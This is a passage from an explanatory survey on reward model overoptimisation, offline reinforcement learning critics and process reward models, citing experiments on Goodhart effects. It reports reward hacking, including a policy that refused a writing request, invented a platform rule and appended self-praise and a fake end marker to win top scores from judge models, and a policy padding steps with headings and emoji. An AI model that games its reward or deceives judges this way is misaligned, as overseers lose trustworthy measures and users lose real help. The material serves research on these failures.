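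Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores on text from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 nats from the original policy, but its average score would rise by only 0.026. A critic that outputs a probability of success can't have heavy-tailed errors, since its score stays between 0 and 1.

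Light tails are much less reassuring when error and quality are linked, and Kwa and colleagues accept that they probably are in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst outputs. In this case, optimisation drives the true goal towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

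Measuring true reward throughout training would normally take many human judgements. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this "gold" model, then used the labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimised against each small model and tracked the gold model's score, which they did not use for optimisation.

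They did this in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the small reward model picks one, so no policy training takes place. The KL divergence follows directly from $n$, as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly on a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, the gold score followed

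$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. In the example with normal distributions, the true value equals $d$, so $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute an $\alpha$ below 1 to regressional Goodhart, and most of $\beta$ to errors outside the reward model's training distribution.

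The two formulas differ in how far past the peak the curve returns to zero. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Some later accounts miss this difference. For instance, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives a reinforcement learning formula with the best-of-$n$ shape, in which the penalty is proportional to the KL divergence itself.

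The best-of-$n$ formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several alternatives, and it can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-$n$ shape, fitted about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

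Changing the scale of the experiment had four main effects:

- **Reward model size:** In larger reward models $\beta$ was smaller, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with size.
- **Preference data:** Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times did not help, whereas collecting four times as many did.
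- **Policy size:** A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between learned and gold scores.
- **Method:** Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal learned scores.

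A KL divergence that is safe for one optimisation method may not be safe for another. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

These curves also leave out the gold model's errors in modelling human judgement, so a real training run could lose further reward where the labels differ from what people want.

### How much optimisation a given amount of data supports

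Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of preference data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive one from a simple model and test it.

In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the responses relevant, and the developers have $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses. Whatever the training method, a policy with a KL budget of $K$ nats can raise true reward by at most

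$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, is the gain a perfect scorer achieves. With $\sigma = 1$ and $K = 8$, it equals 4, as in the earlier example. The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others, so on average the policy can't do better than the best relevant response among those $2M$. The maximum of many normal variables grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and scorer that reach the bound up to a constant factor.

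More data justifies only slightly more optimisation. The useful KL budget grows with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats. If every response is relevant, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the maximum true reward by about 8%.

The bound caps the reward but doesn't by itself predict that it will fall. In the proof, the scorer gives every response outside the data the average reward, so a policy with too large a KL budget stops improving but gets no worse. Real scorers overrate some of those responses, so a policy optimised against them can get worse.

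For the test, the gold labels came from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the researchers trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-$n$ with various $n$, and recorded the peak gold score for each reward model. For the smallest reward model, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

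The formula also fit well when the method was to tilt the distribution over the sampled responses instead of choosing one. In each of the ten combinations of model size, method and label noise, it explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation. The lowest figures came from tests with noisy labels, where about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest reward model, a line in $\log M$ fitted almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better with noisy labels. The difference between the two fits was clearer for the larger reward models when the labels were noiseless. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, so they tested the formula only on selecting and reweighting samples from a fixed policy.

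### Recent training runs

Experiments in 2026 found the same rise and fall when a language model acted as the judge during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. A cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, marked which items on a checklist each answer satisfied, and the reward was the weighted share of satisfied items. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to use for the training reward.

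On the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The decline was steeper in science, where the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. The stronger judge's scores also fell for policies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Leaving out a random half of the checklist at each training step reduced the fall in science from 21.5 points to 16.4, which suggests that using a fixed checklist contributed to the decline.

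The form of a reward model's training signal can also affect how much optimisation it withstands. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model trained only on an expert model's numerical scores led to overoptimisation within 200 steps in every round of training. A reward model also trained on the expert's written feedback withstood much more optimisation.

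Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the stronger judge could not make its score fall while the training judge's score rose. But a judge's errors can also change as the policy changes, and then even a rise in the stronger judge's score may be misleading.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They used its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9, to train judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first. Their scores served as the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

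When the training judge did not reason, the results resembled Gao and colleagues' curves. Most policies reached the maximum score from their training judge, but the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger training judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps.

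When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, one policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, refused and claimed that a platform rule forbade it. It then added a marker to suggest that the response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule banning exactly this request. The gold judge accepted the invented rule and awarded 9 out of 9. The researchers inspected roughly 100 of this policy's outputs, and all of them used the same strategy.

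Changing the gold judge's instructions to target the trick did not stop it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their scaling laws might break down once policies could manipulate the scorer, which they thought models at the time could not do.

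A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did not predict what happened in training. The table compares five of Liu and colleagues' judges. An agreement score of 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policy's gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's checklists | 89.7 | Falls |
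| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rises |

The gold score kept rising only under judges that had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning; reasoning alone was not enough. Imitation may have passed on the gold judge's errors along with its standards, so that the gold judge also gave high scores to outputs that the small judge had overrated. If so, true reward fell under every judge in the table, but the gold score did not show the drop in the last two rows.

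Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about reasoning. They trained story-writing policies with online direct preference optimisation, in which a judge picks the better of two fresh outputs and training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size. But judges that gave only an answer trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to a gold judge with 32 billion parameters. The average gap at the peak was 126 Elo points, or about a 67% win rate on the usual scale. By the end of training, policies trained with reasoning judges had fallen an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for the others.

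The choice of gold judge helps reconcile the two studies. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge gave answers without reasoning, and their reasoning judges learned only by reinforcement learning, which also failed for Liu and colleagues. In both studies, policies got the highest gold scores when trained with the judge most similar to the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that preferences shared by the training and gold judges could explain part of their result. When they asked a different, larger judge to compare the best outputs from two of the settings, it preferred the policies trained with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to settle the question.

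Raychev and colleagues' results also show that a more accurate scorer can be a worse training reward. One reasoning judge reached 79.2% accuracy partway through training and 82.3% at the end, but the earlier version trained the stronger policy. Larger policies also peaked sooner. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their peak at the end, around step 460. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, though their results don't show why. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect. Their larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, and it had moved less far from its starting point after the same number of steps.

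## Extrapolation error when the critic learns from a fixed dataset

A reward model learns from outside labels, but a critic in offline reinforcement learning, where no new data arrive, learns largely from its own earlier estimates. An error about one action can therefore spread to others.

Each record in the fixed dataset contains a state $s$, the action $a$ taken in that state, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Offline training suits tasks where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as in robotics and healthcare. Researchers mostly test it on simulated robots and video games, where they can run the finished policy and measure its true return.

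### How one overestimate spreads

Standard methods train the critic by moving its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the action that the current policy would take next. The state, action, reward and next state all come from the dataset, but $\pi(s')$ may not. If the dataset contains nothing like that action in that state, no record constrains the critic's estimate for it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. They add that it can also arise when the dataset has too few samples of a random outcome, or when most of the records concern actions that the current policy rarely takes.

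Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states, A and B, and two actions, here called pushing and returning. Pushing in A earns 1 and leads to B. Returning from B earns nothing and leads back to A. Pushing in B also earns nothing. The dataset contains only the best behaviour, pushing in A and returning from B. With a discount factor of 0.9, pushing in A is worth $1/(1-0.9^2) = 5.26$ and returning from B is worth 4.74.

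The critic in this example estimates an action's value from similar states where the dataset contains the same action. The dataset contains only one push, so the critic estimates 5.26 for pushing in either state. Its estimates are exactly right for every action in the dataset, but the dataset has no push in B, and there the estimate is wrong. Because it is still higher than the estimate for returning, a policy that follows the critic pushes in B and earns nothing.

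The critic's estimates for actions in the dataset stay accurate only because its targets use next actions from the dataset. If the targets instead used the next action with the highest estimate, even one missing from the data, the target for pushing in A would include the estimate for pushing in B, which always equals the estimate for pushing in A. That estimate would rise until $Q = 1 + 0.9Q$, which gives 10, almost twice the true value. The error about the unseen action would thus spread to an action in the data. If the estimate for the unseen push were 20% higher than for the seen one, each update would replace $Q$ with $1 + 1.08Q$, and the estimate would grow without limit.

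Extrapolation can also make the critic's estimates too low, but the policy picks the actions that the critic overrates. If the policy could act in the environment, it would push in B, earn nothing and produce a record that lowers the estimate. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, so no such record is added.

### Learning from another agent's experience

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters, mainly on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, which improves the policy by following the critic's slope. In each test, a new agent learned only from data that another DDPG agent had collected.

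| Dataset | Source of the data | Result for the new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything another agent did in 1 million steps of training, with a lot of random noise added for variety | Poor performance and unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | The growing record of an agent that is learning from the same record at the same time | Much worse than the other agent in every trial, with diverging value estimates |
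| Imitation | 1 million steps by a fully trained agent | Value estimates diverge rapidly and the agent fails to learn |

The concurrent test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, but only the agent that chose the actions in the dataset had stable value estimates. The imitation result shows that a critic can learn poorly from expert data. An expert rarely makes mistakes, so its data contains little evidence that mistakes lead to low returns, and the new agent soon began to take actions that the expert would not have taken.

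A fixed dataset's variety can matter more than the quality of the behaviour it records. On two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, DDPG learned successfully from only 5,000 steps of random behaviour. These tasks have so few possible situations that random actions cover most of them.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) extended the concurrent test to 57 Atari games and called it tandem learning. The agents had no separate policy. Each took the action its critic rated highest, apart from occasional random moves. The active agent played the game while the passive agent learned from identical batches of data in the same order. Only their random starting parameters differed, yet the passive agent generally failed to learn to play well. After 100 million steps, the two critics rated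 different actions highest in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive critic strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

Bootstrapping explained the growing overestimates but not the poor play. Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive critic the targets computed for the active one, so both critics learned from the same data and targets. The passive critic stopped overestimating relative to the active one, but the agent still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. The targets covered only actions in the data, so the critic could still misjudge the values of other actions.

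Training also failed in an even more favourable set-up. The researchers copied a well-trained agent, kept the original playing without further learning, and trained the copy on the data this produced. The copy began with the same parameters, so the data came from its own starting policy. Its performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. The researchers then removed bootstrapping by training the copy's critic to predict the returns the original had obtained. The critic learned to predict these returns accurately, but the performance of the policy that took its highest-rated actions collapsed.

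This last result applies directly to frozen critics, which also learn from an earlier policy's returns. A critic can be accurate on every test of that policy's behaviour and still badly misjudge actions that the policy seldom took. Adding some of the passive agent's own experience helped greatly, but further training on the same data made the agent worse.

The critic's flexibility also contributed. When the passive agent shared most of its network with the active one and trained only the final layer, it performed as well as the active agent. Zhuang, Bian and colleagues found a related effect in a small test in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Restricting how the critic's parameters could change made it less accurate when it learned from true values, but more accurate when it bootstrapped from data that didn't match the current policy.

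### One policy improvement against a frozen critic

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) found in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* that a critic that never adapts to the new policy was often the best option, which is surprising given these failures.

Their one-step method begins by imitating $\beta$, the policy that collected the data, and fitting a critic to $Q^\beta$, the value of each action if $\beta$ makes all later choices. The targets use the next action recorded in the dataset, so they never depend on an unseen action. The researchers then freeze the critic and train a new policy $\pi$ for 100,000 steps. In one version, the policy maximises

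$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\hat{Q}^\beta(s,a)\right] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \beta)$$

where a larger $\alpha$ keeps the new policy closer to the old one.

They compared this with two methods that refit the critic on the same dataset during policy training. The targets for refitting include the critic's own estimates for the new policy's actions. The multi-step method alternates five times between 20,000 policy updates and 200,000 critic updates. The iterative method, the usual choice in earlier work, makes two critic updates for every policy update. All three methods started from the same kind of pretrained critic and made the same number of policy updates. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

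| Robot | Policy that collected the data | One-step (frozen critic) | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Partly trained | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d | Partly trained | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper | Partly trained | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Partly trained and expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d | Partly trained and expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
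| Hopper | Partly trained and expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Walker2d | Random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper | Random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

On data from partly trained policies, the frozen critic beat the better of the two alternatives by 8 to 29 points. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compared three versions of the one-step method with the best published results for iterative methods, and the best one-step version scored higher on 10 of 16 datasets. They chose each method's settings by running policies in the simulator, which a developer with only a fixed dataset could not do. This probably helped the iterative methods more, since the wrong setting could make their performance fall sharply, while the one-step method was much less sensitive to its settings.

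A frozen critic can work because improving on $\beta$ does not require the new policy's value. Kakade and Langford proved in 2002 that the difference in expected return $J$ between any two policies is

$$J(\pi) - J(\beta) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\left[Q^\beta(s,\pi) - Q^\beta(s,\beta)\right]$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, and $Q^\beta(s,\pi)$ is the average of $Q^\beta$ over the new policy's actions. The formula contains only the old policy's action values. If the new policy's actions are better by this measure in every state it visits, the new policy is better overall, even though the critic has never evaluated it. However, training averages over states in the dataset, not over $d^\pi$. The KL penalty matters because the two distributions are similar only while the new policy stays close to the old one.

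Refitting the critic on the same data causes two problems. The first is distribution shift, which makes the value estimates less accurate as the policy moves away from the behaviour policy $\beta$. Brandfonbrener and colleagues confirmed this by training critics from scratch on a separate sample of data from $\beta$. These critics tended to have larger squared errors for policies with a greater KL divergence from $\beta$.

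They call the other problem iterative error exploitation. Let $\varepsilon(s,a)$ be the error that the fixed dataset introduces into the critic's update for one action. If this error is the same whichever policy the critic evaluates, the critic's estimate is

$$\hat{Q}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The second term has the same form as a return, with errors in place of rewards. Each round of policy improvement therefore trains the policy to collect errors as well as rewards, and the next round of critic training carries those errors back to earlier states. If every action in some repeated behaviour has an error of 0.1, a critic with a discount factor of 0.99 overestimates the behaviour's value by $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. The one-step critic's errors also add up, but along trajectories of $\beta$, where data are plentiful and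 errors are small.

The assumption that errors don't depend on the policy is a simplification, but an experiment supports the explanation. The critics trained during the iterative method overestimated the values of its policies. Critics trained from scratch on separate data did not, even though their squared errors also grew, so the policy had exploited errors particular to the critic it was trained against.

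Iterative methods, which refit the critic, do better than one-step methods when the data cover enough of the possible behaviour. On random HalfCheetah data, the best published score for an iterative method was 35.4, while no one-step version exceeded 6.9. Random behaviour explores widely, which keeps the errors small, but it rarely leads to success, so the value of continuing to act randomly gives little information about what a good policy could achieve. Refitting the critic lets it build on each improvement. However, mixing in surprisingly little data from a partly trained policy was enough for the one-step method to win.

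In a small grid world, changing 20% of the behaviour that generated the data reversed whether one round of policy improvement beat several. One corner of the grid gives a reward of 1, and two of the walls give noisy rewards that average −0.5. When the data came from a mixture of 20% optimal and 80% random behaviour, one round produced the best policy, and further rounds led it towards squares where the noisy rewards happened to be high. When the worst possible behaviour replaced the optimal 20%, several rounds did much better than one, because the data covered the noisy squares well and the values of the policy that collected it gave little information about how to reach the good corner from far away.

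Brandfonbrener's one-step policies succeeded with much the same kind of critic that made Ostrovski's agents collapse. The tasks differed, but so did how freely the policies could depart from the data. Ostrovski's agents took the highest-rated of all possible actions, while the one-step policies were penalized for departing from $\beta$ or chose only among actions that $\beta$ might have taken. Freezing the critic prevents errors from building up over repeated updates, but it doesn't remove existing errors.

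### Remedies

Many offline methods limit the policy to actions resembling those in the data. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), by Fujimoto and colleagues, does this with a generative model trained on the dataset, which proposes 10 plausible actions. A second network adjusts each one slightly, and the policy takes the one the critic rates highest. BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy in every main test, including those where DDPG had failed. On expert data, allowing larger adjustments reduced performance and made the value estimates less stable.

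Fujimoto and colleagues also tried training the policy to favour actions on which several critics agreed. Groups of 4 and 10 critics produced stable value estimates, but the policies still departed from the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ. Agreement between critics is therefore not a reliable sign that the data covers an action well.

**Conservative Q-learning** changes the critic instead. It lowers estimates for actions that the policy favours and raises them for actions in the dataset. Its training loss, as given in *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is in essence

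$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \beta}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \beta}\left[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\right]$$

If the critic can adjust each action's estimate separately, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

The penalty on an action depends on how much more often the policy takes it than it appears in the dataset. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and the policy takes an action half the time, but the action makes up only 5% of the dataset. The penalty lowers the critic's estimate for that action by 0.9. If there is only one other action, its estimate rises by 0.05, and the average estimate over the policy's actions falls by 0.43. So when a policy exploits an overrated rare action, the penalty lowers the critic's estimate for that action.

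*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced the method, proves that the policy's estimated value is then a lower bound on its true value. The guarantee requires a large enough $\alpha$ and applies only to the average over the policy's actions. Individual actions can therefore still be overestimated, as in the example of the action whose estimate rose by 0.05.

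According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), conservative critics tend to underestimate values too much. The average reduction in the example is $\alpha$ times a measure called the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence between the policy and the data, so it grows quickly as the policy moves away from the data, even when the new actions are better. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that conservative Q-learning performed worse as the share of random behaviour in a mixture of random and expert data increased. Part of that decline may be due to the smaller amount of expert data. A later variant, Cal-QL, stops lowering an estimate once it reaches the value of a reference policy.

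**Implicit Q-learning** avoids estimating unseen actions during critic training. It learns a second function, $V(s)$, which approximates the value of the best actions that the dataset contains for a state. The target for $Q(s,a)$ is then $r + \gamma V(s')$, with no need to ask what the current policy would do. To fit $V$, the method minimises an asymmetric squared error:

$$L = \left|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{u < 0\}\right| u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

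With $\tau = 0.5$, errors in both directions count equally and $V$ is the average value of the dataset's actions. A higher $\tau$ gives more weight to actions that are better than $V$. If 10% of the actions in a state are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, $V$ is 0.1 at $\tau = 0.5$, 0.5 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.92 at $\tau = 0.99$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that $V$ approaches the best value in the data as $\tau$ approaches 1, and that an intermediate setting such as 0.7 balances using the best actions against the risk of being misled by noise.

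Implicit Q-learning therefore includes the one-step critic as a special case. At $\tau = 0.5$ it learns the value of the data-collecting policy, and at higher settings it can combine good decisions from different parts of the dataset. The policy then learns by imitating the dataset's actions, with more weight on those the critic rates above average. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced the method mainly to avoid unseen actions. Avoiding them protects the critic's targets, but the critic still returns an estimate for any action, so another method of training the policy could exploit it.

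### What a stronger search finds

If a critic overestimates the value of actions outside the data, searching more thoroughly for actions with high estimates should make the policy worse. *Policy Agnostic RL* (Mark, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the cross-entropy method, which starts from random actions, keeps those with the highest estimates, samples new actions around them and repeats. The critic was trained with Cal-QL, so it already had some protection against overestimation.

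The researchers compared the cross-entropy search with their own method, PA-RL, which stays closer to the data. PA-RL samples 32 actions from a policy pretrained on the dataset, keeps the 10 that the critic rates highest, improves each with up to 10 small steps along the critic's gradient, and trains the policy to imitate the results. After offline training, PA-RL scored between 59 and 78 out of 100 on three simulated kitchen tasks with a robot arm. The search scored at or near zero on every task tested.

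To see why, Mark and colleagues compared the critic's predictions for the actions the search chose with the discounted returns those actions earned. On a kitchen task whose dataset included optimal behaviour, the predictions at the end of offline training were far above the returns, because the search had found actions that maximised the critic's score but did not work. These predictions were even higher than those made after the robot had practised and was performing much better.

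That critic could only output values within a fixed range, which limited the size of its errors. On another kitchen task, the researchers used a critic without such a limit, and the overestimates were much larger. It came to predict large positive returns, although the task's rewards were never above zero and so no true return could be positive. Limiting the critic's output therefore prevents absurd estimates, but it didn't stop the policy from failing.

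The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the search, because the cross-entropy method also chose the actions used to train the critic, so bootstrapping may have added to the overestimates. Starting the search from a pretrained policy made it much more competitive, although PA-RL still scored 42% higher after offline training. Where the search starts seems to matter at least as much as how the critic is trained.

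### How far a policy can move

Offline methods still depend on limiting how far the policy moves from the data. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) measured the effect of relaxing that limit in TD3+BC, a method that rewards the policy for a high estimate from the critic and penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the one in the dataset. They varied the weight on the critic's estimate in experiments on nine datasets of simulated robots walking or running. The critic kept learning from the same data throughout.

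They also tested a chain of four policies. The first stays close to the data, each later one stays close to the policy before it, and only the last is used. Each policy gets a quarter of the total weight.

| Total weight on the critic | TD3+BC, average score | Chain of four policies, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| 1.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| 10 to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

In the TD3+BC column, two-thirds of the combinations of dataset and weight in the highest range scored below 20, which shows how damaging it is to trust the critic too much.

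The chain's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. Its first policy is in effect TD3+BC with a quarter of the stated weight, and only this policy supplies the actions for the critic's targets. In the middle range, the last policy scored only 9.1 points more than the first, so the first must have averaged about 71. Most of the 38-point gap over TD3+BC therefore came from training the critic with a cautious policy. Anchoring each later policy to its predecessor, rather than to the first policy, made little difference and lowered the average score by 0.7 points.

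The remaining gain of 9.1 points suggests that the final policy can safely move further from the data than the policy used in the critic's targets. Choi and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary TD3+BC, the chain's first policy chose actions closer to those in the dataset, while its last policy chose actions further away. But at total weights between 12 and 20, the last policy did no better than the first.

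Choi and colleagues repeated the exercise with critics from implicit Q-learning, whose targets don't depend on the policy. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, a policy trained by weighted imitation of the dataset kept its high returns at a weight of 1.5. A policy that followed the critic's slope failed at the same nominal weight, even though it was penalized for leaving the data and took only one step of improvement. The comparison is not exact, because the same weight may let the policy move further in one method than in the other. But the failure shows that a policy can exploit a critic even when the critic's training never involved an unseen action.

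## How policies exploit reward models that score each step

Scoring every step of a solution gives a policy more ways to raise its learned score than scoring only the finished answer does. The policy can add steps, merge several steps into one, or fill its output with whatever kind of step scores well. The process reward models discussed here stay fixed while the policy trains.

### From step labels to step rewards

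Process reward models learn from solutions with a label for each step. PRM800K, the most widely used dataset of correctness labels for steps, has about 800,000 human judgements on solutions to 12,000 maths problems.

During policy training, software splits each new solution into steps, often at blank lines. The process reward model takes the problem and the solution so far as input and scores the latest step. The step's last token receives this score as its reward, and the other tokens receive zero.

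How the algorithm combines the step scores determines which outputs it favours. For example, a reward model might give 0.9 to any easy step, including a plan or a restatement of the problem, and 0.7 to a correct but harder calculation.

| Output | Sum | Average | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution: three easy steps and the calculation | 3.4 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| The same solution with six more easy steps | 8.8 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
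| Twenty steps of planning, no calculation | 18.0 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| One opening sentence | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

A verifier would give 1 to the first two outputs and 0 to the others. The sum rewards adding steps of almost any kind. The average and the worst-step score both reward leaving out the calculation, because it is the only step that scores below 0.9. An outcome reward model, which gives the finished solution a single score, could also overrate a long or vague answer, but the number of steps plays no part in calculating its reward.

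Worst-step scoring also favours shorter solutions when the reward model makes random mistakes. If it wrongly gives a low score to 2% of correct steps, a correct solution with four steps has an 8% chance of a low score, and one with twenty steps has a 33% chance.

### When every extra step pays

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared outcome and process reward models in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained both from the same 1.5-billion-parameter language model, then used each to supplement a verifier's reward in PPO training on MATH, a set of competition problems. The policy received the verifier's reward on every problem.

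Adding the outcome reward model made little difference. With the process reward model, solutions grew longer and contained more steps, and accuracy fell below that from training with the verifier alone. On a problem asking for the tenth term of a sequence, the policy wrote short headings such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. It later wrote single words and an emoji. These scored 0.12 to 0.20, but every positive step score adds to the return. The return for this output was about 146, whereas the verifier's reward for a correct answer is at most 1.

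Gao, Xu and colleagues tested two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so most steps receive no reward and poor steps receive a negative one. Delta uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps as the reward, so most scores cancel in the total, much as they do in potential-based shaping. Both remedies stabilised the training of policies with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Under Clip, an empty answer receives no process penalty, so the policy still needs the verifier's reward as an incentive to solve the problem.

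*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar exploit. A model trained to write critiques learned to repeat identical ones, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell.

### The PURE experiments

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that adding up step scores is the main cause of exploitation. Their method, PURE, uses the worst step's score instead. Developers who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions typically rank each one by its lowest step score, and PURE applies the same rule in training.

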